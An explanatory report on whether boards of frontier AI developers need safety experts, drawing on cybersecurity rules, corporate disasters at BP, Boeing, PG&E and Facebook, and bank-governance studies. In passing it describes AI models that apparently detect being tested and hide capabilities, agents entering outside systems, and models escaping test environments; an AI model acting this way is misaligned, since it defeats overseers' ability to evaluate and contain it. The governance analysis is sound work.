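New York's Department of Financial Services, which licenses banks, insurers and other financial companies in the state, amended its cybersecurity rules in November 2023. A draft a year earlier would have required boards to have sufficient expertise and knowledge of cybersecurity, or advisers who did. The final version requires only a sufficient understanding of cybersecurity to oversee the risk, which may include using advisers. Directors must also receive regular reports from management and confirm that the company devotes enough resources to cybersecurity. Every year, the chief executive (or whoever ranks highest) and the head of information security must sign a statement that the company complied with the rules, or say where it did not. The department therefore requires more than the SEC does, but it still lets boards rely on advisers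 for expertise.

The European Union concentrates on training directors. Its NIS2 directive, which member states had to put into national law by October 2024, covers organisations in sectors such as energy, transport, health care and cloud computing. Directors must approve and oversee their organisation's security measures, and national law must make it possible to hold them liable if the organisation breaks the rules. They must also take training that gives them enough knowledge to identify risks and assess how the organisation manages them. The Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied to financial companies since January 2025, requires directors to keep their knowledge of technology risk up to date, including through regular training suited to their company's risks. Neither law requires boards to include a specialist or directors to pass an exam.

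The Reserve Bank of India chose a stricter rule. Its November 2023 direction, which took effect in April 2024, requires most banks and larger finance companies to have a board committee on information technology strategy that has at least three directors and meets quarterly. Every member must be able to understand and evaluate information systems and their risks. The chair must be an independent director with at least seven years' experience of managing information systems or leading technology or cybersecurity projects. The Fed's rule for risk experts doesn't require them to be independent or to have a set number of years' experience.

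India's rule is a counterexample to the practical objection that nobody could write a test for directors' technical knowledge. Its seven-year minimum is arbitrary, since a person could spend those years badly, but a company can check whether a candidate meets it. The rule also requires the specialist's colleagues to know something about the subject, so the board has both an expert and a general level of understanding.

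These approaches would affect the AI developer whose tester suspects the model recognised its test differently. Under a training rule like the EU's, the directors would probably know that models can behave differently when they detect a test, and would ask management about it. New York's approach would let them hire an adviser to judge management's answer, but they would have to see the need for one and choose someone management had not recommended. A chair who met an Indian-style standard for AI safety could judge much of the answer personally and would be harder to reassure with a confident presentation.

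### Which of the SEC's reasons apply to frontier AI

Managers and their staff design and run safety tests at AI developers, just as they do most cybersecurity work elsewhere. The SEC's point about the division of labor therefore applies, and expert directors would not rerun the tests themselves. But that point depends on directors being able to trust what managers tell them about the results. A supermarket's managers may spend too little on security, but they gain nothing from a break-in, whereas an AI developer's managers gain from releasing a model on time. A director who can check managers' reading of a test is therefore more useful at an AI developer.

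The claim that generalists can oversee technical matters is only partly convincing for AI. Generalists can ask useful questions about procedure at any company. For cybersecurity, they can also draw on established standards, insurers, professional testers and a long record of attacks on other companies, so the SEC could reasonably expect a company to buy a fairly standard assessment of its defenses. Methods for testing frontier models are newer and less settled, and an AI developer's directors may have to judge whether the method works.

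The objection to single-subject directors is even weaker. At most companies, cyberattacks are one danger among many, and they come from outside. At a frontier AI developer, the product is the source of the danger, and the skills that make a model useful to programmers can also make it good at breaking into computers, as OpenAI's agents showed when they entered outside systems in 2026. Decisions about safety are therefore also decisions about the main business, so a director who understands AI safety is no more narrow than a bank director who understands loans.

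A rule for frontier developers would also avoid one of the SEC's problems, which was that information about directors' expertise might not matter at every company. The SEC's proposal covered thousands of businesses, including many for which a cyberattack would be only a nuisance, while a frontier rule could cover a handful. If the five developers that promised independent safety committees under the Accord each needed three experts, as Fan and Nguyen propose, they would need 15. Even 15 may be hard to find if most of the best candidates work for the developers or own their shares, and the shortage would be much more serious if lawmakers covered every AI startup, as Fan and Nguyen also propose.

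The SEC also asked a narrower question than AI lawmakers would. Its job is mainly to protect investors, so it asked whether investors could make sound decisions without knowing about directors' expertise. Even if they can, that doesn't mean the public is protected from dangerous models.

One of the SEC's reasons does count strongly against copying Item 407(j) for AI. The SEC expected companies that valued a director's expertise to disclose it voluntarily, and OpenAI did publicise the qualifications of Kolter and Christiano. Most directors of the other leading developers are also well known, and their careers are easy to look up. Requiring these companies to list their experts would give the public little new information, and would add little pressure on a company whose controller is content without an expert director.

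## Where have companies been made to add safety expertise after disasters or misconduct?

Companies that have had a disaster or broken the law have faced firmer demands about their directors than the SEC proposed for companies in general. BP, Boeing, California's electricity companies and Facebook all faced pressure to appoint directors with specific expertise. The pressure ranged from a public recommendation to a court order.

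### BP after the Texas City explosion

On 23 March 2005, workers restarting a unit at BP's refinery in Texas City, Texas, overfilled a tower. Flammable liquid escaped and ignited, and the explosions killed 15 people and injured 180. The US Chemical Safety Board, a federal agency that investigates chemical accidents, blamed BP's leaders in London as well as the refinery. According to the agency's *Recommendations Status Change Summary*, executives had told the refinery to cut its 2005 spending by a further 25% despite three major accidents there in 2004. A committee of BP's board monitored safety, but no director had a background in refinery operations or process safety.

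Process safety means preventing leaks, fires and explosions at plants that handle dangerous materials. A company can be good at preventing everyday injuries, such as falls, and bad at process safety. In January 2007, a panel led by James Baker, a former US secretary of state, concluded that BP had mistaken better injury rates for a sign that process safety at its refineries was under control. A director who knew the field should have seen that injury rates do not measure process safety.

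In March 2007 the agency recommended that BP appoint another director with "specific professional expertise and experience in refinery operations and process safety" and put that person on the committee that monitored safety. It asked for a non-executive director, meaning one who does not work for the company. That excluded John Manzoni, who ran BP's refining business and already sat on the board.

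BP could lawfully have ignored the recommendation, because the Chemical Safety Board has no regulatory powers. The agency can publish its findings and report whether a company has responded, but it cannot impose a fine. Pitcher (2007), in *BP rejects US Chemical Safety Board's finding of institutionalised culture*, reported that BP "strongly disagreed" with the agency's finding that the company had an institutionalised culture of poor safety.

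BP told the agency that it agreed with the spirit of the recommendation, but it met the recommendation by other means. It added several directors whose experience related to overseeing process safety, hired an independent refinery expert to advise the committee, and had the committee regularly review safety indicators. The agency closed the recommendation as an "Acceptable Alternative Action" on 25 May 2016, more than nine years after making it. In January 2013, it had closed a related recommendation on reporting safety indicators to senior executives, and the Chemical Safety Board (2013) recorded BP's response to that one simply as acceptable.

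The agency did not name the new directors, but they probably included Frank Bowman, who joined BP's board in November 2010. Bowman was a retired admiral who had run the US Navy's nuclear propulsion program and served on Baker's panel. His experience was relevant to preventing catastrophic accidents, but it came from reactors, so he was not the refinery specialist the agency had asked for. The refinery knowledge came mostly from the outside adviser, who had no vote.

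BP's safety record was poor while the recommendation was open. In October 2009 the federal workplace safety regulator proposed fining the company $87 million for failing to fix hazards at the same refinery. In April 2010 an explosion on the Deepwater Horizon, a rig drilling for BP in the Gulf of Mexico, killed 11 people and caused the largest marine oil spill in history. Bowman arrived too late to have influenced either. The agency that made the recommendation had also defined the expertise by the refinery accident it was investigating. A refinery specialist appointed in 2007 might have pressed the company about Texas City, but would not necessarily have known much about deep-water wells.

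### Boeing after the 737 MAX crashes

Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed, in Indonesia in October 2018 and in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing 346 people. Both times, a faulty sensor reading led the flight-control software to push the plane's nose down repeatedly. Shareholders sued the directors on the company's behalf for breaching their *Caremark* duty to watch for serious dangers.

The Delaware Court of Chancery's *In re The Boeing Company Derivative Litigation* (2021) let most of the case against the directors proceed. According to the law firm Potter Anderson's *In Re The Boeing Company Derivative Litigation*, the judge, Morgan Zurn, dismissed the claims against Boeing's officers and one of those against the directors. Because the directors had asked for an early dismissal, she had to accept the shareholders' well-pleaded allegations as true. Her opinion therefore describes what the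 shareholders might have proved at a trial, which never took place.

The D&O Diary (2021) summarises the two main claims. The first was that the board had set up no means of overseeing airplane safety before the first crash. No committee had the job, the full board did not discuss safety regularly, and managers reported on it only when they chose to. The second was that the directors ignored warnings after the crash that something was wrong with the plane. They first held a call about the accident 25 days after it happened, and attendance was optional.

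These complaints closely resemble those against the board of the ice-cream maker Blue Bell, and lack of expertise is not prominent among them. Boeing's directors in 2018 included Lawrence Kellner, a former chief executive of Continental Airlines; David Calhoun, who had run General Electric's aircraft engine business; and chief executive Dennis Muilenburg, an aerospace engineer. A rule requiring one aviation expert, even an independent one, would have changed nothing. In 2019, after the second crash, Boeing created a permanent board committee on aerospace safety, which addressed the problem more directly than such a rule would have.

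Boeing's shareholders wanted more expertise on its board. Under a settlement with them announced in November 2021, Boeing had to add, within a year, a director with experience in aviation or aerospace, engineering, or product safety oversight, and to keep at least three directors with such experience. It also had to keep the jobs of chairman and chief executive separate and appoint an ombudsperson to whom certain employees could take safety concerns. The directors' insurers paid Boeing $237.5 million, and the directors admitted no wrongdoing. The court approved the settlement in February 2022, so the shareholders could have gone back to court if Boeing had not complied.

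The requirement for a new director was easy to meet because it joined the acceptable kinds of experience with "or". Somebody who had designed car engines would arguably have qualified without knowing anything about aircraft or having run a safety program. Boeing chose people with more relevant experience. David Gitlin, a former president of the aircraft-parts maker Collins Aerospace, joined the board in 2022, within the time allowed. David Joyce, who had run General Electric's engine business, had joined in August 2021, before either the ruling or the settlement.

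On 5 January 2024 a door plug, a panel that fills an unused exit, blew out of an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX 9 in flight. Nobody died. Workers at Boeing's factory had removed the plug to allow a repair and reinstalled it without the four bolts that hold it in place, and Boeing had no record of the removal. In June 2025 the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates air accidents, attributed the accident to Boeing's failure to give its factory workers adequate training, guidance and oversight.

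By the time of the door plug accident, Boeing's board had a safety committee and several directors who had run aerospace businesses, and neither prevented it. Directors can't check bolts themselves, but they can ask whether the company records every part that workers remove, and a former head of an engine factory should know to ask this. Outsiders don't know whether any director did, or whether the committee prevented other accidents. The accident is therefore evidence that such directors are not sufficient, but not that they don't help.

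Kellner and Calhoun, the two outside directors with the most obvious aviation experience at the time of the crashes, later became chairman and chief executive, respectively. Both left those posts in 2024.

### California's electricity companies after the wildfires

Power lines owned by Pacific Gas and Electric (PG&E) started the Camp Fire of November 2018, which killed 85 people and destroyed most of the town of Paradise. Facing large claims for this and earlier fires, PG&E filed for bankruptcy in January 2019 and replaced most of its board. At a meeting in April 2019, members of the California Public Utilities Commission, the state's utility regulator, questioned the safety qualifications of the company's ten new directors and incoming chief executive, according to Insurance Journal's *California Regulators Skeptical of PG&E's Promise to Improve Safety* (2019).

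Three months later the state passed AB 1054, which reorganised how California pays for wildfires. It offered electricity companies a safety certification, now called a certificate. To qualify under section 8389 of the Public Utilities Code, in the version FindLaw gives for January 2026, a company must have a board safety committee "composed of members with relevant safety experience". It also needs an approved wildfire prevention plan, executive pay that rewards safety, and a way for its board to report to regulators on safety issues.

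In California, an electricity company can owe compensation for a fire its equipment started even if it was not careless. AB 1054 set up a fund to help pay the largest claims. If the commission then finds that the company acted reasonably, the company can recover its costs from customers and need not repay the fund. Otherwise, its shareholders may have to bear the loss. The Office of Energy Infrastructure Safety's *Certificate (Formerly Safety Certification) FAQ* explains that the commission presumes a company with a certificate acted reasonably unless somebody shows otherwise. A certificate may also limit how much the company has to repay if the commission decides against it. After a big fire, either advantage could be worth billions of dollars.

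Of the four cases, this is the closest to a license condition, a duty a company must meet to keep official permission to operate. A company without a certificate can still sell electricity, but it would be exposed to losses like those that helped bankrupt PG&E, so companies have a strong reason to seat a qualified committee.

**How the state checks.** The office that wrote the FAQ, a state agency separate from the commission, issues the certificates. The draft guidelines in its *Public Comment Period for and Notice of Public Meeting to Discuss Adoption* (2024) asked each company for the following:

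- a résumé for every member of the safety committee, and a summary of their relevant safety education and experience
- a description of the committee's place in the company's decisions
- a report on the main subjects the committee had covered since the last certificate
- the committee's recommendations and whether the company had carried them out, with an explanation if it had not or if there were none.

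The office adopted guidelines that August and new ones in 2025. Neither the statute nor the draft sets a minimum number of years, lists acceptable jobs or says that the experience must relate to fire. The office therefore has some freedom to decide what experience is relevant, but no clear standard for rejecting anyone. The public can read each company's application and has 30 days to comment, including on whether a director is qualified.

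A certificate lasts 12 months. The company must apply again before it expires and report every quarter on what the safety committee recommended and what happened to earlier recommendations. Southern California Edison (2026) filed such a report for the first quarter of 2026. If the office doubts a company's statements in one of these reports, it must carry out an audit. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee has no comparable duty to the public, and its part in the 2026 training pauses is unknown.

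PG&E applied for its first safety certification in August 2019 and named seven directors, all independent, as its safety committee. The attachments to *Request for Initial Safety Certification Pursuant to P.U.C. § 8389* (Lewis, 2019) show that people can gain "relevant safety experience" in very different careers. Frederick Buckman had a doctorate in nuclear engineering, had been chief nuclear officer at a Michigan utility, and later ran that company while it won three national safety awards. Nora Mead Brownell had regulated energy companies for the federal government and Pennsylvania, and had served for seven years on the safety committee of National Grid, a British and American utility.

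Jeffrey Bleich was a lawyer and a former ambassador to Australia. As ambassador, he was responsible for the safety of embassy staff, received briefings on wildfires and took part in flood rescues. His listed experience also included training as the emergency coordinator for his law firm's San Francisco office, and lawsuits about fires caused by heating systems. Some of this was experience of emergencies, but little of it concerned running power lines safely. Perhaps that mattered less on a committee that also included Buckman and Brownell. However, the law applies to every member of the committee, and PG&E evidently thought he met it.

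The commission granted the certification later that month. In October one of PG&E's transmission lines started the Kincade Fire, which burned nearly 78,000 acres in Sonoma County.

PG&E's safety committee was also older than the law. The company set it up in September 2017 to settle a shareholder lawsuit. On paper, the committee could meet the chief safety officer separately and demand reports from any senior manager, and its minutes had to record any dispute or unreasonable delay over those reports. The Camp Fire started 14 months later. Most of the directors at that time had left before PG&E applied, so the case is weak evidence about the 2019 committee. But it does show that a company's equipment can remain dangerous even when its safety committee is well designed.

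The certificate could help Southern California Edison after a more recent fire. The utility received one on 11 December 2024, according to a list of documents published by its parent company, Edison International. On 7 January 2025 the Eaton Fire broke out near Los Angeles, killing 19 people. Edison International (2025) said a month later that investigators had not determined the cause. The federal government has since sued the company, alleging that its equipment was responsible. If it was, any hearing over the utility's costs will begin with the presumption that the utility acted reasonably, partly because its board had a qualified safety committee.

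The office certifies only that a company has documented the steps the law requires, not that the company is safe. The law provides no way to revoke a certificate before it expires.

### Facebook after its privacy violations

In 2012 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which protects American consumers, ordered Facebook to stop misleading users about their privacy. The FTC later alleged that Facebook had broken that order, partly by letting outside developers collect information that users thought they had restricted. In July 2019 the company agreed to pay a $5 billion penalty and accept a new 20-year order. It neither admitted nor denied most of the allegations.

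The FTC focused more on who controlled Facebook's directors than on what they knew. Mark Zuckerberg had most of the votes and could choose or remove any director, so the new order created an independent privacy committee of the board. An independent nominating committee approves its members, and removing one takes a supermajority vote.

The FTC's *Stipulated Order for Civil Penalty, Monetary Judgment, and Injunctive Relief* (2019) sets baseline requirements for every member. Members must be able to understand corporate compliance programs and to "read and understand data protection and privacy policies and procedures", and they must have any other privacy and compliance experience reasonably necessary for the job. Most competent lawyers or executives would have the required abilities. The experience requirement could be demanding, but the nominating committee decides what is necessary and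 whether a candidate has it. The FTC has no role in approving individual members.

The order gives the committee more power than its members' qualifications might suggest. Facebook needs the committee's approval to appoint the officers who run the privacy program, and a majority of the committee's votes to remove them. An outside assessor, whom both the committee and the FTC must approve, examines the program every two years. JD Supra notes that managers may not attend the committee's meetings with the assessor, and that the assessor may not rely on managers' assertions. OpenAI's independent directors had no outside assessment like this in 2023.

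A federal court entered the order in April 2020 and kept authority to enforce the settlement. The FTC can seek further penalties if the company breaks the new terms. But a challenge to a director's qualifications would be hard to win, because the director only has to be qualified in the nominating committee's opinion. The FTC would probably have to show that the committee had not honestly formed that opinion.

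Facebook chose Nancy Killefer as one of the members, and she joined its board in March 2020. She had been a senior partner at the consulting firm McKinsey and had managed finances and operations at the US Treasury. That experience was good preparation for overseeing a large compliance program, but she was not a privacy specialist, and the order did not require her to be one.

Two of the FTC's five commissioners voted against the settlement. One of them, Rohit Chopra, argued that it did not change the company's structure or the financial incentives that had led to the violations. The majority replied that the penalty was among the largest in American history and that the order imposed significant new duties on the company.

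The dispute resumed in May 2023, when the FTC proposed stricter terms, including a ban on making money from the data of users under 18. The FTC alleged that the assessor had found serious gaps in the privacy program and that Facebook, by then called Meta, had misled parents about whom their children could talk to on its Messenger Kids app. Meta contests the proposal and, in its response to the FTC, describes the Messenger Kids problems as technical errors that it disclosed itself.

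The Messenger Kids errors happened before the committee existed, so they are not evidence against its members. The alleged gaps in the program are more relevant, because the committee was supposed to oversee it. But an assessor approved by the committee reported those gaps, as the order intended. It is not publicly known whether the directors then pressed managers to close them.

Meta also argues that the FTC could not have won the terms of the 2019 order in court, and obtained them only because the company agreed. If Meta is right, a regulator with similar powers could not order an AI developer to create an expert committee. The regulator would first need a violation serious enough to make the developer want to settle.

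### How specific and enforceable were the four demands?

| Company | Expertise demanded | Who judged whether a director qualified | Consequence of refusing |
|---|---|---|---|
| BP | One non-executive director with professional experience of refinery operations and process safety | BP, with the Chemical Safety Board reviewing its response | Public criticism |
| Boeing | One more director with experience in aviation or aerospace, engineering, or product safety oversight | Boeing's board | Shareholders could return to court |
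| California's electricity companies | Relevant safety experience for every member of the safety committee | A state agency, every year | Loss of legal and financial protection after a fire |
| Facebook | Ability to understand compliance programs and privacy policies, and other experience as necessary, for every member of the privacy committee | Independent directors on the nominating committee | Court action and penalties |

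The Chemical Safety Board made the most specific of the four demands, and it could name exactly the expert it wanted because BP did not have to comply. The other three demands had legal or financial consequences, and their wording left the companies much more room. This may be partly because Boeing's directors and Facebook had to agree to the terms. It may also be because a narrow definition in a binding rule can force a company to reject a better candidate and can become outdated when the danger changes.

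The vague wording mattered less in California because the state reviews the committee and its recommendations every year. A company that appointed a weak committee would have to keep publicly submitting résumés that showed its members' poor qualifications, whereas Boeing had to find its additional director only once.

Wording like Boeing's would let a frontier AI developer appoint an engineer who had designed computer chips but never tested a model for dangerous behavior. Under wording like Facebook's, it could appoint a lawyer who understood the company's safety policy but couldn't judge the test results behind it. Wording like BP's would require an outsider who had professionally tested or secured advanced models. That person could question the 5% result in the earlier example, but a cyberattack specialist might be little help if the next danger were biological.

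California's approach would give AI developers a reason to appoint qualified directors without banning those that refused from operating. But people harmed by a model would lose out if the developer's certificate made it harder for them to win compensation. California's certificate mostly avoids this problem because it affects how a company shares the cost of a fire with its customers and the wildfire fund, not whether victims can sue. A version for AI would need a similar reward, but AI developers have neither a common fund nor a regulator that decides what they may charge.

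## Do expert directors reduce risk?

Statistical studies of many companies are a better guide than a single case, such as Boeing's, which cannot settle whether expert directors make a company safer. Most of the useful studies are of banks, and the most careful of those test whether having a risk committee lowers risk, not whether having an expert on the committee does.

### From knowledge to action

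An expert director prevents harm only if five things happen in turn. In the case of the developer that plans to release a model in three weeks, the tester's memo must first reach the director. The director must then recognise that a model that detects a test may be hiding what it can do, and must persuade enough colleagues. The board must vote for a delay or a better test. Finally, management must carry out that decision properly instead of running the old test again.

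If each step has an 80% chance of success once the earlier ones have succeeded, the chance that all five succeed is 0.8⁵, or about 33%. The figures in this example are illustrative, since nobody has measured the real ones.

Expertise mainly improves the second step, recognising the danger, and how much that helps depends on the other four steps. In the table, a board is assumed to recognise the danger 30% of the time without an expert and 80% of the time with one.

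| Chance of success at each of the other four steps | Board acts in time without an expert | Board acts in time with an expert | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 12% | 33% | 20 |
| 60% | 4% | 10% | 6 |
| 40% | 0.8% | 2% | 1.3 |

The same expert does about 16 times as much good on the best of these boards as on the worst. Critics of expertise requirements say an expert can achieve very little, and this is true if managers filter what the board sees and ignore what it decides. But if managers keep the board well informed and carry out its decisions, the board's lack of expertise may be the main remaining problem.

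The arithmetic slightly understates the value of experts, who can do more than recognize a danger. They may know which test records to ask for, and colleagues may find their warnings more convincing. A board may also get several chances to notice the same danger. Three independent chances, each with a 33% probability of success, would raise the overall probability to about 70%. However, the chances are seldom independent, because whatever kept a warning from the directors the first time will probably still be there a few months later.

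### Banks that had to add a committee

The Dodd-Frank Act gave researchers something close to an experiment by forcing some banks to create risk committees that others already had. *Causal Impact of Risk Oversight Functions on Bank Risk* (Balasubramanyan, Daniel and colleagues, 2019), a working paper from the Federal Reserve Bank of Cleveland, used data on 94 listed American banks from 2005 to 2015. Of these, 52 were above the act's original threshold of $10 billion in assets both when it passed and when the Fed checked their size in 2014. In 2010, 38 of the 52 had the required committee and 14 did not.

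The researchers' main measure of risk was the volatility of a bank's daily stock returns. They calculated how much it changed at the 14 banks after each added a committee, then subtracted the change at the other 38. This method, called difference-in-differences, removes the effect of anything that affected both groups equally, such as the end of the financial crisis or the act's other rules. Volatility fell a lot in both groups. It fell slightly less at the banks that had to add a committee, but the difference was small enough to be chance.

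They also used a regression discontinuity, comparing banks on either side of the $10 billion line. A bank with $11 billion in assets should closely resemble one with $9 billion, except that the law required only the larger one to have a committee. If committees reduced risk, volatility should drop at the line. The researchers found no significant drop among banks with between $3 billion and $17 billion in assets. This method is useful because it does not depend on the two groups in the first comparison being alike.

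The researchers also tested the effect of chief risk officers, which the Fed's rules required at banks with at least $50 billion in assets. At banks that had to appoint one, volatility rose relative to the others by about 23% of a typical bank's level. But only four banks had to do so, and their measures of default risk and derivatives trading did not reliably increase.

*What Dodd-Frank Tells Us About the Impact of Risk Oversight Functions* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2023) summarises a later version of the same team's study, with data up to 2018. The team ran 120 variations of the analysis, changing the method and the measure of risk. Having the committee or risk officer was associated with significantly lower risk in 3% of them, significantly higher risk in 14%, and no significant difference in the other 83%. Chance alone would produce about as many lower-risk results as the team found. The higher-risk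 results are too common to dismiss as easily, but the variations reuse the same few banks, so these 17 results are not separate pieces of evidence that oversight increases risk.

Only 14 banks were in the group that had to change, so the study could easily have missed a modest benefit. Balasubramanyan and colleagues could check whether a committee existed, had an independent chair and met every quarter. But they left out the requirement for a risk management expert because they found it impossible to decide objectively from directors' biographies whether a committee had one. If Rossi is right that the members of these committees often lack risk expertise, the study may largely have measured the effect of creating a committee with little of it.

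### Why a useful committee may not lower risk

Stulz, Tompkins and colleagues (2026) argue in *Why Do Bank Boards Have Risk Committees?* that a risk committee's job is to make sure the board can trust the bank's measurements of risk, much as an audit committee makes sure it can trust the accounts. Directors who trust the measurements may reasonably allow more risk. A committee can therefore do its job well while the bank takes as much risk as before, or more.

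In an earlier version of the paper, Stulz, Tompkins and colleagues (2022) gave the example of a bank that measures its trading risk by "value at risk", a loss that it should exceed only on rare days. The true figure is $100 million, but nobody knows this. Without a risk committee, the directors think that if the estimate is $100 million, the true figure could be anywhere from $75 million to $125 million. A committee that has examined the method might narrow the range to between $90 million and $110 million, and the board might then raise the bank's risk limit.

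Suppose the directors in this example will accept a true figure of at most $125 million. If the true figure could be 25% above the estimate, they have to cap the estimate at $100 million. If it could be only 10% above, they can let the estimate rise to about $114 million. With the more accurate estimate, the bank takes more risk on average, although the worst case the directors accept is the same.

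A safety expert at an AI developer could improve its tests, which would give the board more confidence in its safety limits. The board might then approve a more capable model. Whether the public benefited would depend on whether those limits were acceptable in the first place.

Stulz and colleagues therefore expect a good committee to reduce excessive risk, meaning risk with too little return to be worth taking. They measure this with the Sharpe ratio, a stock's return above the risk-free interest rate divided by its volatility. They studied banks above $10 billion from 2003 to 2018 and assumed that those creating a committee from 2010 onward did so because the act forced them to. They found no reduction in risk at these banks. Banks that had voluntarily created a committee earlier had smaller losses on their worst days in the stock market afterward, but higher volatility overall.

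Expertise made more of a difference. Among the banks with voluntary committees, those with more risk experts on the committee had better Sharpe ratios and fewer bad loans. Moving from a committee with no experts to one that was half experts was associated with a reduction in bad loans equal to 0.25% of the bank's assets. Banks with committees had bad loans of about 0.5% of assets in 2006, so the reduction would be about half.

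This is the most encouraging result for supporters of expertise requirements, but it has several weaknesses. The researchers counted anyone with an MBA or a master's degree in finance as a risk expert, along with former finance chiefs, treasurers and people with experience of another company's risk committee. A director could therefore qualify without having managed any risk. The committees created from 2010 onward are the closest thing in the data to a legal requirement, and on those committees more expertise was associated with higher loan losses as well as higher profits. The 2022 version, which used a somewhat different sample and cutoff date, found no reduction in risk even at banks with voluntary committees.

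A bank that wants to control its risks is also more likely to create a risk committee and recruit experts for it, so the bank's caution may explain why it has fewer bad loans. A law can make a reluctant bank create a committee without making it more cautious. Some of the early committees may not have been voluntary, however. The share of large banks with one jumped from 42% in 2008 to 57% in 2009, and Stulz and colleagues suggest that supervisors may have pushed some banks to create them.

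Selection can also make oversight look worse than it is. In 2006, banks with risk committees were larger and more complex and had thinner capital cushions. Companies outside finance often set up a risk committee after a cyberattack. A simple comparison would show more trouble at companies with committees, even though the trouble, or the expectation of it, may have come before the committee.

### Financial experts and the crisis of 2008

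*Financial Expertise of the Board, Risk Taking, and Performance* (Minton, Taillard and Williamson, 2014) found that American banks with more financial experts among their independent directors took more risk before the 2007–2008 financial crisis. These banks performed slightly better than others before the crisis and much worse once it began. The researchers think the experts supported the extra risk.

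That would make sense if the experts were serving shareholders, as Wishnick thinks Silicon Valley Bank's risk committee did. A director who understands complicated securities is equally well placed to spot a dangerous one and to see how much money it might make. Recruitment may also partly explain the results, since a bank planning to trade complicated securities would want directors who understood them.

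Hau and Thum (2009) found almost the opposite at German banks, where boards with less competence in finance had larger losses in the crisis. In *Subprime Crisis and Board (In-)Competence*, they examined the careers of 593 members of the supervisory boards, which oversee the managers but do not include them, at the 29 largest German banks. They scored each member out of 14, with up to three points for education, six for finance experience and five for management experience, as they explain on VoxEU.

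The difference was largely between private banks and state-owned ones. According to INSEAD Knowledge, the private banks' boards scored about three times as high on financial competence, and the state-owned banks lost about three times as much on average. Many of the state-owned banks' board members were political appointees with no banking experience. The German state of Saxony lost €2.73 billion on its bank, Sachsen LB.

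The sample of only 29 banks makes it hard to separate the effect of competence from that of state ownership. State-owned banks faced different political pressures and had different lines of business, either of which could have led to bad investments. Hau, Radach and Thum returned to the subject after the fall of Credit Suisse in *Is Insufficient Supervisory Board Competence a Risk Factor for Banks?* (2024). They say that later research in many countries has confirmed the link between competent boards and bank performance. In Germany, however, they found that boards had become only slightly more competent despite new laws, and that state-owned banks still lagged behind.

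The American and German findings may be compatible. The weakest German boards had members who knew nothing about banking and probably could not have recognised a dangerous investment even if managers had described it accurately. Most American boards presumably had that basic knowledge already, so more expertise may mainly have made them more comfortable with complicated risks. This suggests that the first few knowledgeable directors matter most, and that the effect of adding more depends on whose interests they serve.

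*Banking on the Lawyers* (2023), a study of lawyers on bank boards, also argues that bank directors need the skills to think critically about risk, and that independence is not enough. It emphasises skills such as judging the risk of lawsuits and regulatory trouble. A board can therefore benefit from expertise outside the company's technical field, though a lawyer would be of limited help in judging whether a model had detected that it was being tested.

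### Accounting experts and technology committees

Research on accounting experts suggests that the definition of an expert matters. In a 2005 paper, Mark DeFond, Rebecca Hann and Xuesong Hu examined how share prices moved, relative to the market, in the three days around the announcements that 702 outside directors had joined audit committees. Prices rose when the new director was an expert in accounting. They did not react when the director had only broader financial experience, such as running a company. The SEC had decided to accept this broader experience as financial expertise in its final rule of 2003.

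The share-price gains were concentrated at companies that were already well governed, which fits the idea that expertise helps more when the other steps work. But share prices reflect investors' expectations, not whether the accounts later improved. They are an even worse test for AI safety, because investors might welcome an expert who could be relied on to approve releases.

Julia Higgs and three co-authors found in 2016 that companies with a technology committee on the board were more likely to report a cybersecurity breach in a given year than companies without one. Young committees accounted for most of the difference, and companies became less likely to report a breach as their committees became more established.

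Committees could be associated with more reported breaches without making companies less secure, for at least two reasons. A company that hackers have targeted, or that expects to be targeted, has good reason to create a committee. And a board that starts looking for breaches will find some that had gone unnoticed, so the number of reported breaches can rise while the true number falls. The decline as committees aged is consistent with both explanations, and also with the committees gradually making their companies safer.

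Incident reports would be a seriously flawed measure of safety experts' effect at AI developers, because experts may also improve detection. Suppose a company's models break out of their test environments ten times a year, and the board learns of two cases. An expert joins the board, improves the monitoring and helps cut the true number to six, of which the board learns of five. Reported incidents have more than doubled in the expert's first year, although actual incidents have fallen by 40%. A regulator that judged boards by their incident counts would therefore reward poor monitoring.

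### Access to information

Some of the better evidence concerns how information gets to the board. Aebi, Sabato and Schmid (2012) found that bank stocks did better in 2007 and 2008 if the chief risk officer reported to the board. According to Balasubramanyan and colleagues' summary of that study, having a risk committee made no difference. Ellul and Yerramilli (2013) combined six features of a bank's risk management into an index, and found that banks with higher scores had smaller extreme losses and fewer bad loans. Two of the six features were whether the board committee overseeing risk had a member with risk expertise and how active that committee was. The index doesn't isolate the expert's contribution, but the results suggest that experts work better as part of a strong system.

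The chairs of the bank committees describe much the same thing. In 2017, Stulz and colleagues interviewed 19 chairs of risk committees at financial companies, 14 of them at banks, for an average of more than two hours each. All the chairs who answered a question about their main contact named the chief risk officer, and most said a good relationship with that person was how they learned of problems early. None complained that the chief executive had obstructed them. The chairs had reason to describe their own work generously, but they did gather information themselves instead of just waiting for a quarterly presentation.

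The bank committees spent an average of 54% of their meeting time on regulatory matters, such as preparing for inspections, and some chairs said this took time away from risks they considered more important. A law that gave AI safety committees a long list of compulsory tasks could similarly leave an expert with less time to read test results.

### Would the other directors stop paying attention?

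One objection to having a designated expert is that the rest of the board may leave safety to that person. Suppose six directors with no knowledge of AI each have an independent 10% chance of questioning a flawed safety test. The chance that at least one of them does is about 47%. Adding an expert who would spot the flaw 60% of the time raises the board's chance to about 79% if the other six stay alert, but only to 60% if they stop trying. If the expert would spot it only 40% of the time, a board that left everything to the expert would do worse than it did before. These numbers are illustrative, and they overstate how often the six generalists would catch the flaw, because directors who read the same papers tend to miss the same things.

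Some evidence suggests that measures meant to improve oversight can backfire. Renée Adams, Vanitha Ragunathan and Robert Tumarkin (2021) concluded from a very large sample of listed companies that giving formal authority to committees can harm communication and decisions on the full board. Kim Pernell, Jiwook Jung and Frank Dobbin (2017) found that hiring a chief risk officer led banks to use more derivatives between 1995 and 2010. They attribute this to "moral licensing", in which people who have done something responsible feel freer to take risks afterward. A chief risk officer is not a director, but a board that has just appointed a famous safety researcher might also feel freer to take risks.

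Directors may also defer more readily to an expert who says a model is safe, because the launch can then go ahead. If the expert says the model is dangerous, agreeing may cost the company a billion dollars, so the other directors may want a second opinion. A lone expert could therefore find it easier to reassure the board than to stop a launch.

Supporters can reply that directors without technical knowledge already defer to management. Deferring partly to an expert who does not work for the company should be an improvement, unless the expert is careless or too close to the executives. This reply is strong for boards where nobody has been questioning the tests, and weaker for boards whose generalists have been questioning them well.

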